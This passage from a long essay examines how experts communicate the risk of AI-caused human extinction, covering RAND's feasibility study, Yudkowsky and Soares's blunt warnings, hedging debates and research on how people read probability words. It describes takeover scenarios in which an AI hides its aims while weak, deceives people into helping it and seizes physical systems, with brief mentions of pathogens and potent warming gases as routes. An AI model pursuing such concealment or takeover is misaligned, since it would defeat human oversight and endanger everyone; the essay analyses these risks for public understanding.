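Harford would rather have people think through what might happen. One of Harford's examples comes from Kees van der Heijden, a writer on scenario planning, who met planners at a big maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power but hadn't thought seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, so they wouldn't have known what to build even if their forecast had been perfect.

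The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, runs exercises of this kind on AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a series built around a scenario called Viral Uplift. The series led to a list of things the US government could develop, including better biological surveillance and early warning. People can see why these would be useful without having a p(doom).

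Another RAND team asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician then tried to disprove this. They ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

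Nuclear war probably would not cause extinction, because the team expected some people to survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. Disease was more plausible. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and the AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But certain industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

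The team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as a goal, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep itself running after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks this would be very hard but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it.

This approach gives outsiders something to check. A virologist can dispute a claim about pathogens, but a bare 10% is hard for anyone to evaluate. Benthall makes the same point with a standard formula in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. If the feared hazard is a supervirus, biologists can assess whether one is feasible. If it is, somebody might eventually build one without AI, so public health defences are urgent anyway.

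The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It asks why an AI far cleverer than its designers would use only the three methods that RAND had thought of. It also argues that an AI could take control without killing everyone, and then take as long as it liked to kill the rest. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly 0.01%.

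The Dutch figure is a poor guide to how much force a takeover needs, since the Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the same war and fought on. But the general point is sound. RAND tested direct routes to killing everyone, while many researchers who worry about extinction expect people to lose control first. It is easier for a feasibility test to show that one route would work than to rule out every route.

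The RAND team also failed to keep probabilities out of the discussion. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* turned "very hard" into "highly unlikely" and put "probably won't kill us all" in its headline. This changed the meaning, because someone capable enough can be likely to succeed at a very hard task.

### The number left unsaid

People can still supply a figure when a writer declines to give one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, supported Coxon without giving a percentage, and wrote that AI "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, Newport quotes Marks's post alongside Hubinger's and finds both shocking. A reader might take Marks's "could" to mean one chance in a thousand or one in two.

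Government decisions also imply rough odds. Suppose a precaution costs $1 trillion and would halve the risk of extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $2.2 million, the value implied by AIRO's thresholds, extinction would cost $17,600 trillion. The precaution is worth buying if the risk is above about 0.011%, or one in 9,000. A government that turns it down because all the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the risk were lower than that, unless it doubts that the precaution would work.

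Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this calculation is what worries them. Nearly every published p(doom) is far above 0.011%, so almost any of them would justify spending the trillion dollars. They compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the stakes are infinite. But their own writing implies a rough number too. They say Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their limit for that label near 0.015%, still high enough to justify the precaution.

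Aryeh Englander, who researches ways to model AI risk, raised a different objection in a comment at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay. Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that restricting AI development would make extinction more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor say it probably would. Englander concludes only that the uncertainty can't rule out government restrictions on AI, not that governments should impose them.

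The case for inaction is the weakest part of their argument. Their objection that the figures lack support is strong, but it counts against low figures as much as high ones. Their rule that people who want restrictions must prove the need for them does favour inaction, and it is reasonable for laws that limit freedom. But a critic could answer that AI companies also impose a risk on everyone else, and ask why the companies don't have to prove that it is small. Their advice to prefer policies that help at any level of risk works well for pandemic surveillance. It doesn't help a government decide whether to stop the development of a more powerful model, because that depends on how large the danger is.

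In an email that Marcus quoted, Englander suggested starting from the decision that the estimate is meant to inform. People care about p(doom) mostly because a higher figure would make them accept larger sacrifices to reduce the risk. A government could therefore ask whether the chance is high enough for it to act, which is often easier than settling on a single number.

An expert can also give a range and explain where it comes from. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers even a single probability informative if it comes with most of the parts of a complete warning. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but prefers to show the whole spread of possible values because the inputs are uncertain by factors of ten or more. Those inputs are still judgements, so a sceptic needn't accept the result, but can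 at least see which judgement to dispute. When Kauk had language models reason for longer about the same risk, their estimates barely moved but the ranges they gave widened, mostly at the upper end, which a single percentage would not have shown.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this. They want forecasts to come with a clear account of the method and evidence, and they praise the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasons. Hubinger's "I personally think" was a very short account of this kind, and it didn't satisfy the critics. One more sentence saying that the 10% was a judgement, not a calculation, would have answered much of Gold's complaint.

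## Two ways to warn without a percentage

Eliezer Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) about as much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, although he expects AI to kill everyone if companies carry on as they are. He complains that people started trading p(doom) at parties just after he had persuaded them to stop trading made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reasons. The chance of disaster depends on what people do about it, so a listener learns little from a figure that doesn't specify what people will do. People who give the same figure may hold wildly different views about how AI works. Yudkowsky also thinks the figure has come to work like "some sort of weird astrological sign", and most people who give one have had no training in calibration.

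He would rather ask people for the smallest policy they think would prevent extinction. One reader replied that every policy leaves some chance of extinction, so the question only makes sense once somebody decides whether "prevent" means reducing that chance to 10%, 1% or zero.

An expert can warn of extinction without a percentage by saying that everyone will die, as Yudkowsky does, or by starting with harms that people already see, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children. Campaigners who want governments to restrict AI disagree about which approach to take, and each side thinks the other's message will fail.

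### The blunt warning

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* identifies the comparison between AI training and evolution as central to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, but it produced people who want many other things, and some of them use contraception or join celibate religious orders. Training an AI to please its users could likewise produce a system that wants something its makers never intended. The system would have reasons to hide this while it was weak. Once it became far more capable than people, it would pursue its own aims, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to lose the resulting conflict easily.

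They conclude that if anybody builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. The title omits the important condition about methods. They want an immediate ban on research that makes AI more capable, but they would let the research resume in some distant future when the prospects looked better.

Many people defend work on AI safety by multiplying a small chance by huge stakes, as Gowers does. Yudkowsky and Soares think this misstates their case, because they don't believe the chance is small. Yudkowsky has long refused to justify large projects by a tiny probability of a large impact. Soares objects even to the word "risk", because people use it for things that probably won't happen. He says a passenger who sees the car heading for a cliff should shout "stop", not propose a discussion of gravity risks.

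The choice of words also affects which remedies seem reasonable. Annual safety reports might be a sensible response to a 1% danger, but they look useless to someone who thinks extinction is likely. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this view by comparing moderate safety measures to wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

A flat prediction doesn't show how confident the speaker is. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer found Yudkowsky and Soares "kind of cagey" about their probability in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and guessed 95% to 99%. His own figure is under 25%, and he describes most people in AI safety as uncertain, with estimates such as 5%, 15% or 30%. People with estimates this low would be exaggerating if they warned that "everyone dies", but they could accurately say that "everyone might die".

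Failed predictions also do more damage to a speaker who expressed no doubt. The book lists dangers that people ignored, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, responds with predicted disasters that never happened, including Malthus's population collapse, the millennium bug and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. Shariatmadari fairly adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

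### Does hedging backfire?

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. In his essay for the institute, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners copy the speaker's attitude. If an expert sounds ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone, people treat the belief as shameful. If the expert sounds as though the threat is obvious and serious, people are more likely to take it seriously. Soares is talking about what experts say, not their manner, and he accepts that arrogance can put people off.

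Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons against leading with job losses, terrorism or data centres' water use. Speakers tend to sound slightly off when they make arguments they consider secondary, and listeners notice and stop trusting them. Starting with these topics is probably unnecessary, because officials are willing to hear about superintelligence. Measures against deepfakes or terrorism wouldn't stop companies from building superintelligence. And there may not be time to lead the public from familiar problems to the unfamiliar one.

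Soares's best-known evidence is a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had clearly misjudged him, but since he was already worried, the story doesn't show that blunt speech persuades officials who aren't.

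Soares also draws on the failure of SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatens extinction and to include much tougher rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend who helped write it concluded that a slightly milder version might have survived, but Soares thought the bill failed because it was too mild. Senator Ted Cruz complained that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance complained that it would entrench the existing tech companies. Soares took these complaints as signs that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry, because people who expected AI to kill everyone would not ask for annual reports. He admits that he and his friend each read the episode as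 support for what they already believed. Other people who work on AI risk think a tougher bill would only have been easier to attack.

He finds the praise for his book more persuasive. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. That is a striking response to a book with that title. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately wouldn't do so in public. No one sent a hedged version of the book to a similar group, so we can't tell from the endorsements how much the bluntness helped.

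### Coxon's charge against senior staff

According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation posts that many executives and senior researchers he had worked with "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. If he is right, the public hears milder warnings than these experts think are justified, and reporters have no way to correct for the difference.

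Several insiders confirmed the fear. Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). The softening is harder to confirm, because it depends on private conversations that only Coxon and his colleagues heard. Some executives had also made alarming statements in public. Amodei had already given his 25% estimate, and days before Coxon resigned, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was entering a frightening phase that would be hard to control.

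A cautious phrase can be honest. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects the replies to Coxon, including one from Jason Wolfe of OpenAI. Wolfe didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a safe path. His hedge is probably sincere, but a listener can't easily tell it from one added to sound respectable.

Coxon's warning is less definite than it sounds. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which gives an event and a deadline but not a probability. The 10% figure came from Hubinger, in his reply.

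Coxon's posts reached a huge audience when the American public was already angry at the industry. Fortune (2026) points out that opinion had turned against data centres only that February and March. Researchers who had resigned with similar warnings in 2023 and 2024 had no such advantage, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't prove that blunt warnings work.

### The one-sentence statement of 2023

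In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said in a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside ...". The warning was between blunt and cautious because it mentioned extinction outright but gave no probability, deadline or policy.

People with very different beliefs could sign the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. The signatories included Hinton, Altman and Amodei, as well as Yudkowsky and Soares. They had to agree that extinction was a real possibility and that reducing the danger deserved serious effort, but not on whether the chance was 1% or 99%, whether the danger would come from terrorists or from an AI that nobody could control, or when it would arrive. Signing didn't require Altman and Amodei to stop building AI, or Yudkowsky to stop calling for a ban. Many of them would not have signed a statement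 that included a percentage or a list of demands. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said at the time that a long menu of interventions would have diluted the message.

Readers had to fill in what the signatories left out, including how likely extinction was. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was about how much priority the problem deserves. Someone who took it as a guide to likelihood could arrive at almost any figure, because pandemics occur several times a century and have never come close to killing everyone, while a full-scale nuclear war has never happened. The long list of eminent signatories could also suggest that they agreed on the odds, although their published estimates differ enormously.

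Yudkowsky and Soares open their book with the statement and then argue that it is too mild, according to Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*. Other critics of the statement think it was too frightening to be useful.

### Jobs and children first

After Coxon's posts, a Fortune reporter (2026) complained about "another doomsday AI post" that leaves the public anxious and unsure what to do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had already tried to explain why such warnings don't lead to action. They accept that AI might cause human extinction and want strict laws to prevent it, but they don't think talking about extinction will get those laws passed.

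Trippenbach and colleagues think the 2023 statement has drawn more attention than any other extinction warning so far, but they find little strong evidence that warnings of this kind increased interest in regulation. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out and then fell. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old, and a lawsuit over a chatbot's part in it. They admit that search figures are volatile and don't reliably predict lasting activism.

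They blame three features of human psychology. First, people avoid reminders of their own death, and when they can't, they tend to play down the message and hold on more tightly to what they already believe. Psychologists call this explanation terror management theory, and on this view people notice a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then dismiss it. Second, people underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling, so a forecast about AI that keeps improving itself feels unrealistic. Third, people engage best with information they can connect to their own lives, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and films about one make it seem like a fantasy about killer robots.

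All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that no experiment has shown that the ideas apply to warnings about AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case because it influenced public opinion. They reply that millions of people remembered the Second World War and every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima. But most Americans alive in 1983 had been born after the war. If pictures and lessons could make nuclear war vivid to them, a good film might do the same for AI.

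The alternative is to start with something people can easily imagine, such as harm to jobs or children. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries and found that 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The paper also cites polls in which around 60% worry about losing control of AI, so the public seems at least as worried about that as about jobs. The case for leading with jobs and children therefore has to be that these worries are more likely to make people act, as the paper's own message test found.

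They expect pressure over everyday harms to produce laws that also reduce the larger danger. A campaign about chatbots and teenagers could lead to mandatory pre-release safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, which could later apply to more dangerous systems. Their model is environmentalism, which combined air pollution, wildlife and energy into a single cause. They acknowledge that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots.

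Soares agrees that the remedies overlap a little but doubts that governments will arrive at an adequate response to superintelligence by accident while focused on another problem. Much of this dispute is about what counts as adequate. A campaign about teenagers could plausibly lead to audits and testing, which would be enough if those measures would prevent a catastrophe. But Soares believes that only a worldwide ban would work, and it is hard to see how parents' anger at chatbots would lead to one.

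His objection about honesty is strong against campaigners who care mainly about extinction but never mention it. It is weaker against someone who talks about jobs first and explains the danger of extinction later, and it doesn't apply to people who think present harms matter more.

### The argument that extinction talk helps the companies

Those people often object to extinction warnings on moral grounds. In March 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors responded to an open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI. They argued that imagined catastrophes distract from harms that companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few hands. On this view, warning that "AI" might kill everyone also makes the technology seem responsible, when the people in companies who decide what to build should answer for the results.

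In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Cory Doctorow calls worry about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy" (mostlysignssomeportents, 2026). A company benefits if investors believe its product is powerful enough to end the world. Axios reports a second suspicion, that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation that would favour them as the dominant companies.

Insiders have good answers to the charge that their warnings are cynical. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic. Drake Thomas, who still works there, said he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. But a sincere warning can raise a company's share price, so evidence about motives doesn't settle whether the warnings help the companies.

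Speaking bluntly doesn't seem to remove the suspicion either. Soares had blamed SB 1047's mildness for the impression that it would protect the big AI companies, but in September 2026 critics made much the same complaint about some of the bluntest warnings company staff had ever given.

Doctorow doesn't believe that current techniques will lead to intelligence. If he is wrong, worrying about intelligent AI is not a distraction in the sense he means. Someone who thinks the danger is real could still object to extinction warnings, but they would have to show that the warnings draw effort away from present harms. The total amount of public concern isn't necessarily fixed. Hearing that AI might kill everyone could make people less interested in biased software, or it could make them more suspicious of AI companies in general.

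### Which claims can be tested

These arguments depend on claims about audiences. Researchers can test several of those claims with surveys and another against the record of legislation, though surveys can't establish whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

| Argument | What it assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn bluntly | People take a flat warning more seriously than a hedged one | A version with a number or a hedge wins as much concern and trust |
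| Warn bluntly | People distrust experts who lead with lesser worries | Experts who start with jobs or children are trusted just as much |
| Lead with nearer harms to win support | Messages about jobs and children move more people to act | Extinction messages produce as many signatures, calls or votes |
| Lead with nearer harms to win support | The resulting laws also restrain the most dangerous systems | Lawmakers stop at narrow fixes such as age limits |
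| Lead with nearer harms because they matter more | Extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms | Concern about present harms stays the same or rises |

Soares and Trippenbach could both be right about the audiences they know. Soares's evidence comes mostly from officials and eminent readers who had time for a dinner or a whole book. Trippenbach and colleagues asked members of the public to choose between short messages. A blunt argument might persuade a senator who hears it explained for an hour but fail as a short message.

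## How people read probability words and percentages

Sherman Kent gave up hope of getting everyone to use the same words for the same odds. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports summarise climate science for governments, still defined seven probability phrases for its authors to use. Psychologists have since tested some of these phrases on thousands of readers, and most of those readers interpreted them differently from the official definitions.

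### The climate panel's vocabulary

The IPCC's phrases run from "exceptionally unlikely", for chances under 1%, to "virtually certain", for chances over 99%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested four of the phrases in between on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. The volunteers read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and gave their best estimate of the probability each phrase was meant to convey. Some saw only the words, others could also open the table of official ranges, and the rest saw a range printed beside each phrase. These are the median estimates, with the first two groups combined under "words".

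| Phrase | Official range | Words | Words and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the extreme phrases as closer to 50% than their official definitions, especially at the low end. They took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean 33%, which is more than three times the official maximum for "very unlikely". An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and follows the IPCC's vocabulary would call it "very unlikely", and a typical reader in this experiment would have taken that to mean 33%. Printing the official range beside the phrase halved readers' estimate, but it was still too high. Letting readers open the table helped much less. Only 7.5% of them gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely within the official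 one.

The wording of the sentences may have caused some of the trouble. The researchers rewrote four sentences to get more examples of low probabilities, and in one of these it was "very unlikely" that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent". Anyone who lost track of the negatives would have answered for the wrong event. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, including some without a second negative.

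Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. According to a summary by Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Printing the numerical range beside the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme phrases and made interpretations more similar across languages.

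Even with the range in front of them, only about 40% of people gave an estimate inside it. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net that some people's own views of the climate may have influenced their answers, although they were asked only what the authors meant. A reader who thinks AI takeover is science fiction might similarly take an expert's 10% to mean a lower chance.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) also recommends that the panel move its boundaries closer to ordinary usage. Budescu and his colleagues derived new ranges from what Americans said the words meant, and about 40% of Australian and British readings fell inside them, compared with 26% for the official ranges. This is partly because the new ranges for the extreme phrases are wider. If "very unlikely" covered everything up to 20%, more readers would interpret it correctly, but they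 would learn less from it. For extinction, that loss would outweigh the gain, because chances of 1% and 10% call for different responses.

### Words, numbers or both

The IPCC experiments always kept the words, so they can't show whether the words helped once readers had the numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, included a group that saw only numbers. They used NATO's scale for intelligence reports, in which "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%. Their 1,202 participants, all from Canada or the United States, looked at the scale and then read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Depending on the version, the forecast gave the chance that half of them would die as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), the word with its range, or the range alone.

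Participants then gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the probability the analyst had in mind. Mandel and Irwin counted the best estimates that fell inside NATO's range and measured how far each one was from its midpoint. They also calculated how much of each participant's own range lay within NATO's. For example, someone who took "unlikely" to mean 20% to 60% would score 50%, because half of that range is below NATO's upper limit of 40%.

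| Measure of agreement | Words | Both | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates inside the official range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Average distance from the middle of the range | 21 points | 14 points | 15 points |
| Part of the reader's own range inside the official one | 40% | 72% | 75% |

People who saw only numbers did as well as those who saw both words and numbers, and the small differences between those two columns could easily be due to chance. People who saw only words did much worse on every measure. Their median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, even though they had seen the scale moments earlier.

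That last result is probably exaggerated. The forecast said that *half* of the civilians would die or survive, so participants who saw no percentage and didn't know what to enter could have taken 50% from the wording. British readers have understood the same word much better. In two 2025 experiments by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, the average interpretations of "unlikely" were 19% and 24%, both within the official ranges of NATO and the IPCC.

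People disagree widely about what other phrases mean. In an online quiz that Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, more than 5,000 people put a number on each of 19 phrases. "Realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of answers, although British officials define it as a chance of 40% to 50% and newspapers often repeat it. Americans' estimates were only about 1.03 times as high as British people's, so writing for an international audience is a smaller problem than the variety of readings within one country. The quiz takers were volunteers, and the general public may vary even more.

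Adding a word to a number can also mislead people. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2016 experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the side effects of a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risk when they read that a side effect occurred in "up to 1 in 10" patients, and overestimated it far more when the word "common" came with the figure. An expert who says "a serious risk, perhaps 10%" may lead people to overestimate the risk in the same way.

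People with lower numeracy (skill with basic arithmetic and probabilities) also have difficulty with verbal scales. Mandel and Irwin found that their interpretations agreed less with NATO's scale. This weakens the argument, often made by organisations, that verbal scales help people who are bad with numbers. But the lowest chance in the experiment was 10% to 40%. Most forecasters' published estimates of extinction risk are lower than that, and people may find small percentages harder to understand.

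### When 50% means "I don't know"

In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, 37% of the people who saw only words gave a best estimate within one point of 50%. Only 9% did so when they saw both words and numbers, and 6% when they saw only numbers. Some of those who answered near 50% may have believed the chance was even, but others were probably using "fifty-fifty" as people do in conversation, to mean that they had no idea.

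Researchers can ask people whether a percentage they gave was an estimate or a way of saying they didn't know. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, put 18 questions about health risks, such as the chance of dying within ten years, to 5,366 Dutch adults. After some of the questions, half the sample had to say whether their answer was a relatively good estimate, they had no idea, or they thought that no one can know. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that people were more likely to choose "no idea" or "no one can know" after answering 50% than after giving any other figure.

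If a survey has no follow-up question, researchers can look for a spike at 50%. Suppose 4% of people answer 40%, 4% answer 60% and 20% answer 50%. If the true opinions follow a smooth curve, about 4% of people really mean 50% and the other 16% probably mean something else. Researchers have to compare 50% with other round numbers, not with 49% and 51%, because people prefer round numbers. More than half of the estimates in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of ten.

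The Dutch survey also tested a way to prevent the problem by having some people type a number and others click on a line running from 0% to 100%. The line cut the share of 50% answers by ten percentage points. Much of that drop occurred because it is hard to click on exactly 50.00, but four points of it remained after the researchers rounded every answer to a whole number. Answers given on the line matched people's health and behaviour at least as well as typed ones, so people weren't clicking at random.

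In Mandel and Irwin's study, 11% of the people who saw only words answered 50% and then gave 50% as both the lowest and highest possible value. Only 0.3% of people in each of the other groups did this. Mandel and Irwin think these answers are more likely to come from people who can't turn a probability word into a number than from people who are certain the chance is exactly even.

The two studies differ on who gives these answers. Dutch people who scored low on numeracy answered "50%" more often than high scorers did (11% versus 7%, rounded). Mandel and Irwin found no such difference, so researchers can't correct for the problem just by excluding people who are bad at arithmetic.

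A few of these answers can badly distort the average in a survey about extinction. If 80% of people think the chance is 5% and the other 20% say 50% because they have no idea, the average is 14%, which nobody believes. The median is still 5%. A poll on p(doom) should therefore report the median and the share of people who said 50%. Experts can also use a number to express uncertainty. Axios describes people in AI labs using 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but to the public it looks like an estimate.

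### "Unlikely" or "a small possibility"

Two phrases can convey about the same probability and still leave people with different beliefs. Juanchich and colleagues compared "unlikely" with "there is a small possibility" in experiments with a total of 4,150 people. In one experiment, 481 British people took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 20%. When they completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…", 97% gave a reason why it wouldn't flood. Only 20% did so when the phrase was "there is a small possibility".

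When a scientist in an imagined discussion called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% of participants thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist said there was "a small possibility". In a later experiment, Juanchich and colleagues found that a range of 10–33% worked like the positive phrase "a small possibility". It drew people's attention to the chance that the event might happen, and they thought more scientists would agree with it than with "unlikely".

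An expert who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and wants people to prepare for it should therefore avoid "unlikely", even though the word is accurate. But the choice of phrase didn't change how worried people were in that later experiment, so the expert still needs a good argument.

When forecasters agree, listeners also tend to raise their estimates more if the forecasts are in words than if they are in numbers. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022) describes a study by Mislavsky and Gaertig in which people heard from two financial advisers. If both advisers gave a share price a 60–69% chance of rising, most listeners settled on 60–69%. If both said a rise was "rather likely", many listeners decided it was "quite likely" or "very likely". The public may therefore infer a larger risk from a dozen AI researchers who each say there is "a real risk" than any of those researchers believes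 in. This is less likely to happen if each researcher says 10%.

### Thirty per cent of what?

Percentages can mislead people too, if the speaker doesn't explain what they refer to. In a survey published in 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and four colleagues asked pedestrians in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on three out of ten days with conditions like tomorrow's. New York was the only city where most people chose that answer. People in the European cities preferred the idea that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by the idea that it would rain over 30% of the area.

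All of these people had understood the number. They disagreed about whether it was a percentage of days, hours or land, which the forecast left unclear. New Yorkers had the advantage of decades of percentage forecasts in the news, while Athenians had seen hardly any. The result is a reason not to assume that percentages work equally well everywhere, even though Budescu's results were similar across languages.

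A p(doom) of 10% is easier to misread than a rain forecast. Someone could take it to mean that a tenth of humanity will die, or that a tenth of experts expect a disaster. The speaker is saying how strongly they expect a disaster, not what share of past cases ended in one, and few listeners will work that out unless the speaker explains it.

Readers also need to know what "doom" means. Vague descriptions of an event seem to affect how people read the probability itself. Budescu and colleagues found that people gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a sea-level rise of 4 metres. The two events differed in other ways, so vagueness may not be the cause, but the researchers reasonably advise authors to define an event before giving its probability.

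### How severity changes a word

People tend to attach a higher number to the same probability phrase when the event is worse. For example, "a slight chance of blindness" sounds likelier than "a slight chance of a headache". Elke Weber and Denis Hilton reported this effect in 1990 in a study of medical forecasts, and Adam Harris and Adam Corner found it again in 2011 with environmental risks.

One possible reason is that speakers choose stronger words for worse events. Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag studied this habit in 2003. Listeners who expect it may discount the words. The IPCC uses its phrases the same way for mild and severe events, so Patt and Schrag feared that the public would underestimate the most damaging effects of climate change.

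Weber and Hilton found that people assign a higher number to a probability phrase when the event is severe and a lower one when it seems rare. Human extinction is as severe as an event can be, and nobody has seen it happen, so a phrase such as "a real possibility" may convey a larger or smaller number than the speaker intended. Experiments on illness and weather can't settle which effect is stronger here. The speaker can avoid most of this guesswork by giving a figure.

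### Christiano's "high risk"

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano began a series of public lectures in Toronto with what he called "the most important sentence", which was that he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world, with people as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. The sentence had a clear event and a deadline, but "high" could mean almost any probability.

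| How a listener might understand "high risk" | Chance over three years |
|---|---|
| A small chance that counts as high because the outcome is so bad | 1% |
| Christiano's later figure of about 10% for the next year, if the risk stays the same each year | 27% |
| Christiano's estimate if AI development continues as fast as possible | about 50% |
| The top third of a scale of low, medium and high | 67–100% |

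Reading "high risk" as a 1% chance is understandable, because many organisations rate risks by combining likelihood with severity, and an unlikely catastrophe can rank as a high risk on such a scale. But a listener who is used to hearing "high" as the opposite of "low" would expect a takeover to happen more often than not.

Christiano then said the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed, and that he hoped governments would slow it down. A week later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The 27% in the table assumes a 10% risk in each of three years (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). Christiano also said that much of the risk comes later, which would raise the three-year total.

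The phrase "more like 10% than 1%" is also imprecise. Any figure above 5.5% is closer to 10% than to 1% in absolute difference, and any figure above about 3.2% is closer in ratio. At 3.2% a year, the three-year risk would be only 9%. Constantin (2026) reduced the comparison to a single number in the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

In the lecture, Christiano described the risk over the next six to twelve months as "meaningful", the word he had also used in September about a loss of control in the very near term. His later answer in the interview suggests that by "meaningful" he meant something nearer 10% than 1%, which people who read only the September warning could not have known.

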